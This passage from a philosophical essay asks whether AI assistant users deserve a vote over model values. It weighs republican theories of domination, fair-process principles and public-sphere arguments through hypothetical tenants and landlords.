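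It also gives users only uncertain support for a vote. Kolodny thinks officials can avoid subordinating citizens if they meet certain conditions, such as acting only for impersonal reasons, living under their own rules, answering to citizens and giving everyone an equal opportunity to influence decisions. But he leaves open whether equal influence is needed if the other conditions hold. Executives who used the same model as everyone else, gave impersonal reasons for each change and had to answer to users might therefore satisfy him without holding a vote.

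### Protection from companies, control over governments

Pettit's own theory raises a more serious difficulty for step 6. He wants laws to protect people from a dominating husband, employer or corporation, but wants citizens to share control over the state. The remedies differ because the state can restrain an employer, but there is no higher body to restrain the state, so its citizens have to. Nora needs a law that ends Torvald's power over her, and a say in how he uses that power would be a poor substitute.

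Domination by itself therefore gives Maria a claim to be free of it. It gives her a claim to a say in the model's values only if she needs that say to be free, or if there is some other reason to share the power.

*Non-domination and democratic legitimacy* objects that Pettit treats democracy as a means to freedom. If democracy matters only because it prevents domination, people have no reason to insist on it where another arrangement would prevent domination just as well. Many philosophers instead base democracy on equality, and they could argue that Maria is entitled to a say because her judgment about how to live counts for as much as an executive's. But this argument wouldn't support step 6 as it stands, because Maria's claim would come from her equality with the executives, whether or not they dominate her. It would also need to explain why she isn't entitled to a say over every newspaper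 she reads.

### The case for treating a developer like an employer

A developer lacks some of the state's most alarming powers, such as the power to arrest people or collect taxes. Pettit also worries about *corralling* power, by which a state forces people to live under its rule or stops them from leaving. A developer can't do that to Maria, though switching may be inconvenient for her. Governments can also change the laws that developers operate under. They can forbid developers to mislead tenants about their rights, just as they can forbid employers to sack people for their opinions.

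The state can also make people less dependent on a developer. Pettit supports welfare laws partly because someone who lacks resources may have to accept terms that put her in another person's power. Free housing advice could protect Priya this way. If she could see a human adviser within a week, the assistant's refusal would only be an annoyance, and she could catch a false answer much more easily.

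A vote might protect Priya less well than a law against misleading tenants, which would protect her even if most users didn't care about her. Kolodny defines two people's formal influence as equal when their votes would have the same chance of deciding the result, assuming every pattern of other votes is equally likely. If a million other people voted on the repairs update, that assumption would give Priya and her landlord each a chance of about 1 in 1,250 of casting the deciding vote. But if 70 per cent of the voters reliably preferred an assistant that avoided legal disputes, her real chance would be practically zero. Kolodny admits that the assumption is unrealistic and that a permanent minority could have equal influence in this sense.

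User votes could also make assistants more alike. A tenants' charity might want to build an assistant that openly takes the tenant's side, but it would have to abandon the idea if enough landlords signed up to outvote the tenants. Users have a strong claim to know whose side the assistant is on. Their claim to change its side seems much weaker, since anyone who wants a different outlook can use another assistant.

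Treating a developer like an employer doesn't rule out a vote for users, since some people think workers are entitled to one. Beckman's theory covers workplaces, and Gray mentions them among the places where people may legitimately demand more democracy. But an employer can tell its staff what to do all day, while Maria's assistant responds only when she asks it something. If workers should have a vote because their employer gives them orders, that reason doesn't apply to Maria.

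### The case for treating a developer like a government

The law can narrow the power to choose a model's values and move it to someone else, but can't abolish it, because any useful assistant has to treat some claims as settled and some advice as sensible. Parliament could forbid false deadlines, but someone would still have to decide whether the assistant should mention compensation before or after the stress of a dispute. If the developer didn't decide, a regulator might, or the order might depend on the text the model happened to learn from. By contrast, when the law stops employers from sacking people for their opinions, nobody else has to take over that power. The power to choose a model's values is more like the power to make laws, which republicans want citizens to control together because a society can't do without it.

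People also disagree about how to use it. Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, points out that an assistant could follow a user's instructions, intentions, preferences, interests or values, which can differ widely. Grace's landlord may instruct an assistant to write a curt refusal when fixing the damp would be in his interests. Gabriel thinks philosophers should try to settle such questions by looking for fair principles that people could endorse on reflection despite their moral differences, rather than by finding the true moral theory.

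In *A Matter of Principle?*, Gabriel (who works at Google DeepMind) and Keeling apply this to two common aims for AI: doing what people intend and being "helpful, honest and harmless". They argue that neither gives enough guidance when several parties are involved. An assistant can help the landlord or help Grace, and an honest answer to him may still harm her. They also think these aims have the wrong kind of justification, and would instead align AI with principles that result from fair processes, so that developers could justify them publicly. In its strongest form, their worry about "unjust value imposition" is that even if a company's answer to a contested question is reasonable, the company has no special right to give that answer to everyone.

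Nick Schuster and Daniel Kilov make a related complaint in *Moral Disagreement and the Limits of AI Value Alignment* (2025). They examine three ways of giving a model moral guidance: collecting many people's moral judgments, training on human ratings, and training with a written constitution. They conclude that none of these makes a model's answers politically legitimate where reasonable people disagree. Steingrüber and Baum reply that these are methods for putting values into a model, whoever has chosen the values. Engineers could train a model the same way on a constitution written by philosophers or on one approved by the public in a referendum. The reply seems right, and it shifts the complaint to the people who choose the principles.

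A fair process doesn't have to involve a vote. John Rawls suggested judging principles of justice by asking what people would accept if they didn't know their own place in society. A developer could ask which housing advice people would want if they didn't know whether they would be landlords or tenants, and its staff could try to answer without consulting either group. The result might be easier to justify to Grace than a majority vote. But a republican would still want to know who could correct the staff if they answered badly, since the company could meet Gabriel and Keeling's demand for justification and still make the final decision itself.

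In *Taking the Public Sphere Seriously*, Stahl makes a stronger case for public control, although he is writing about social media. He draws on Habermas's idea of the public sphere, the discussions in which citizens form opinions and judge their government. Stahl argues that if private owners control the main channels for these discussions, they make it harder for a public to reflect on itself. The owners may then dominate the public as a whole, including people who never use the platforms. He therefore doubts that user-owned cooperatives would be enough. He wants institutions like Europe's public broadcasters, independent of the state but bound by constitutional rules and open to challenge by citizens.

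Stahl's argument doesn't yet fit chat assistants very well. Maria's conversations about evictions are private, and she has several assistants to choose from. The argument would fit better if one or two models wrote much of what people read about politics and drafted much of what they said in reply. Grace would have as good a claim as Maria in that case, because she too belongs to the public whose discussions the models would be shaping. Even so, people don't vote on what a public broadcaster says in each news bulletin. Stahl's proposal would likewise give citizens control over the institution's rules, but it wouldn't give users a special vote on the answers they receive.

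Where lawmakers can describe a wrong clearly enough to forbid it, as with false deadlines and secret sabotage, a developer is like an employer, and users are owed protection. For the remaining choices of emphasis and outlook, a developer is more like a government, especially if people have few assistants to choose from. Maria can reasonably claim some share in controlling those choices, but so can Grace, because she also has to live with the results. They could exercise that claim together as citizens, through laws and public bodies, and Maria's subscription wouldn't entitle her to a larger share.

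This assumes that their government can restrain the developer. Suppose a tenant in Malawi relies on an assistant made in California by a company with no staff or property in her country. Her parliament may have no practical way to enforce a rule against the company. American voters could impose one, but she can't vote there, and those voters have little reason to think about Malawian eviction law. She is more like the American colonists, who depended on a parliament they didn't elect, than like an employee whom the law doesn't yet protect. She has a stronger claim than Maria to a direct say in the developer's decisions, unless governments agree to enforce one another's rules.
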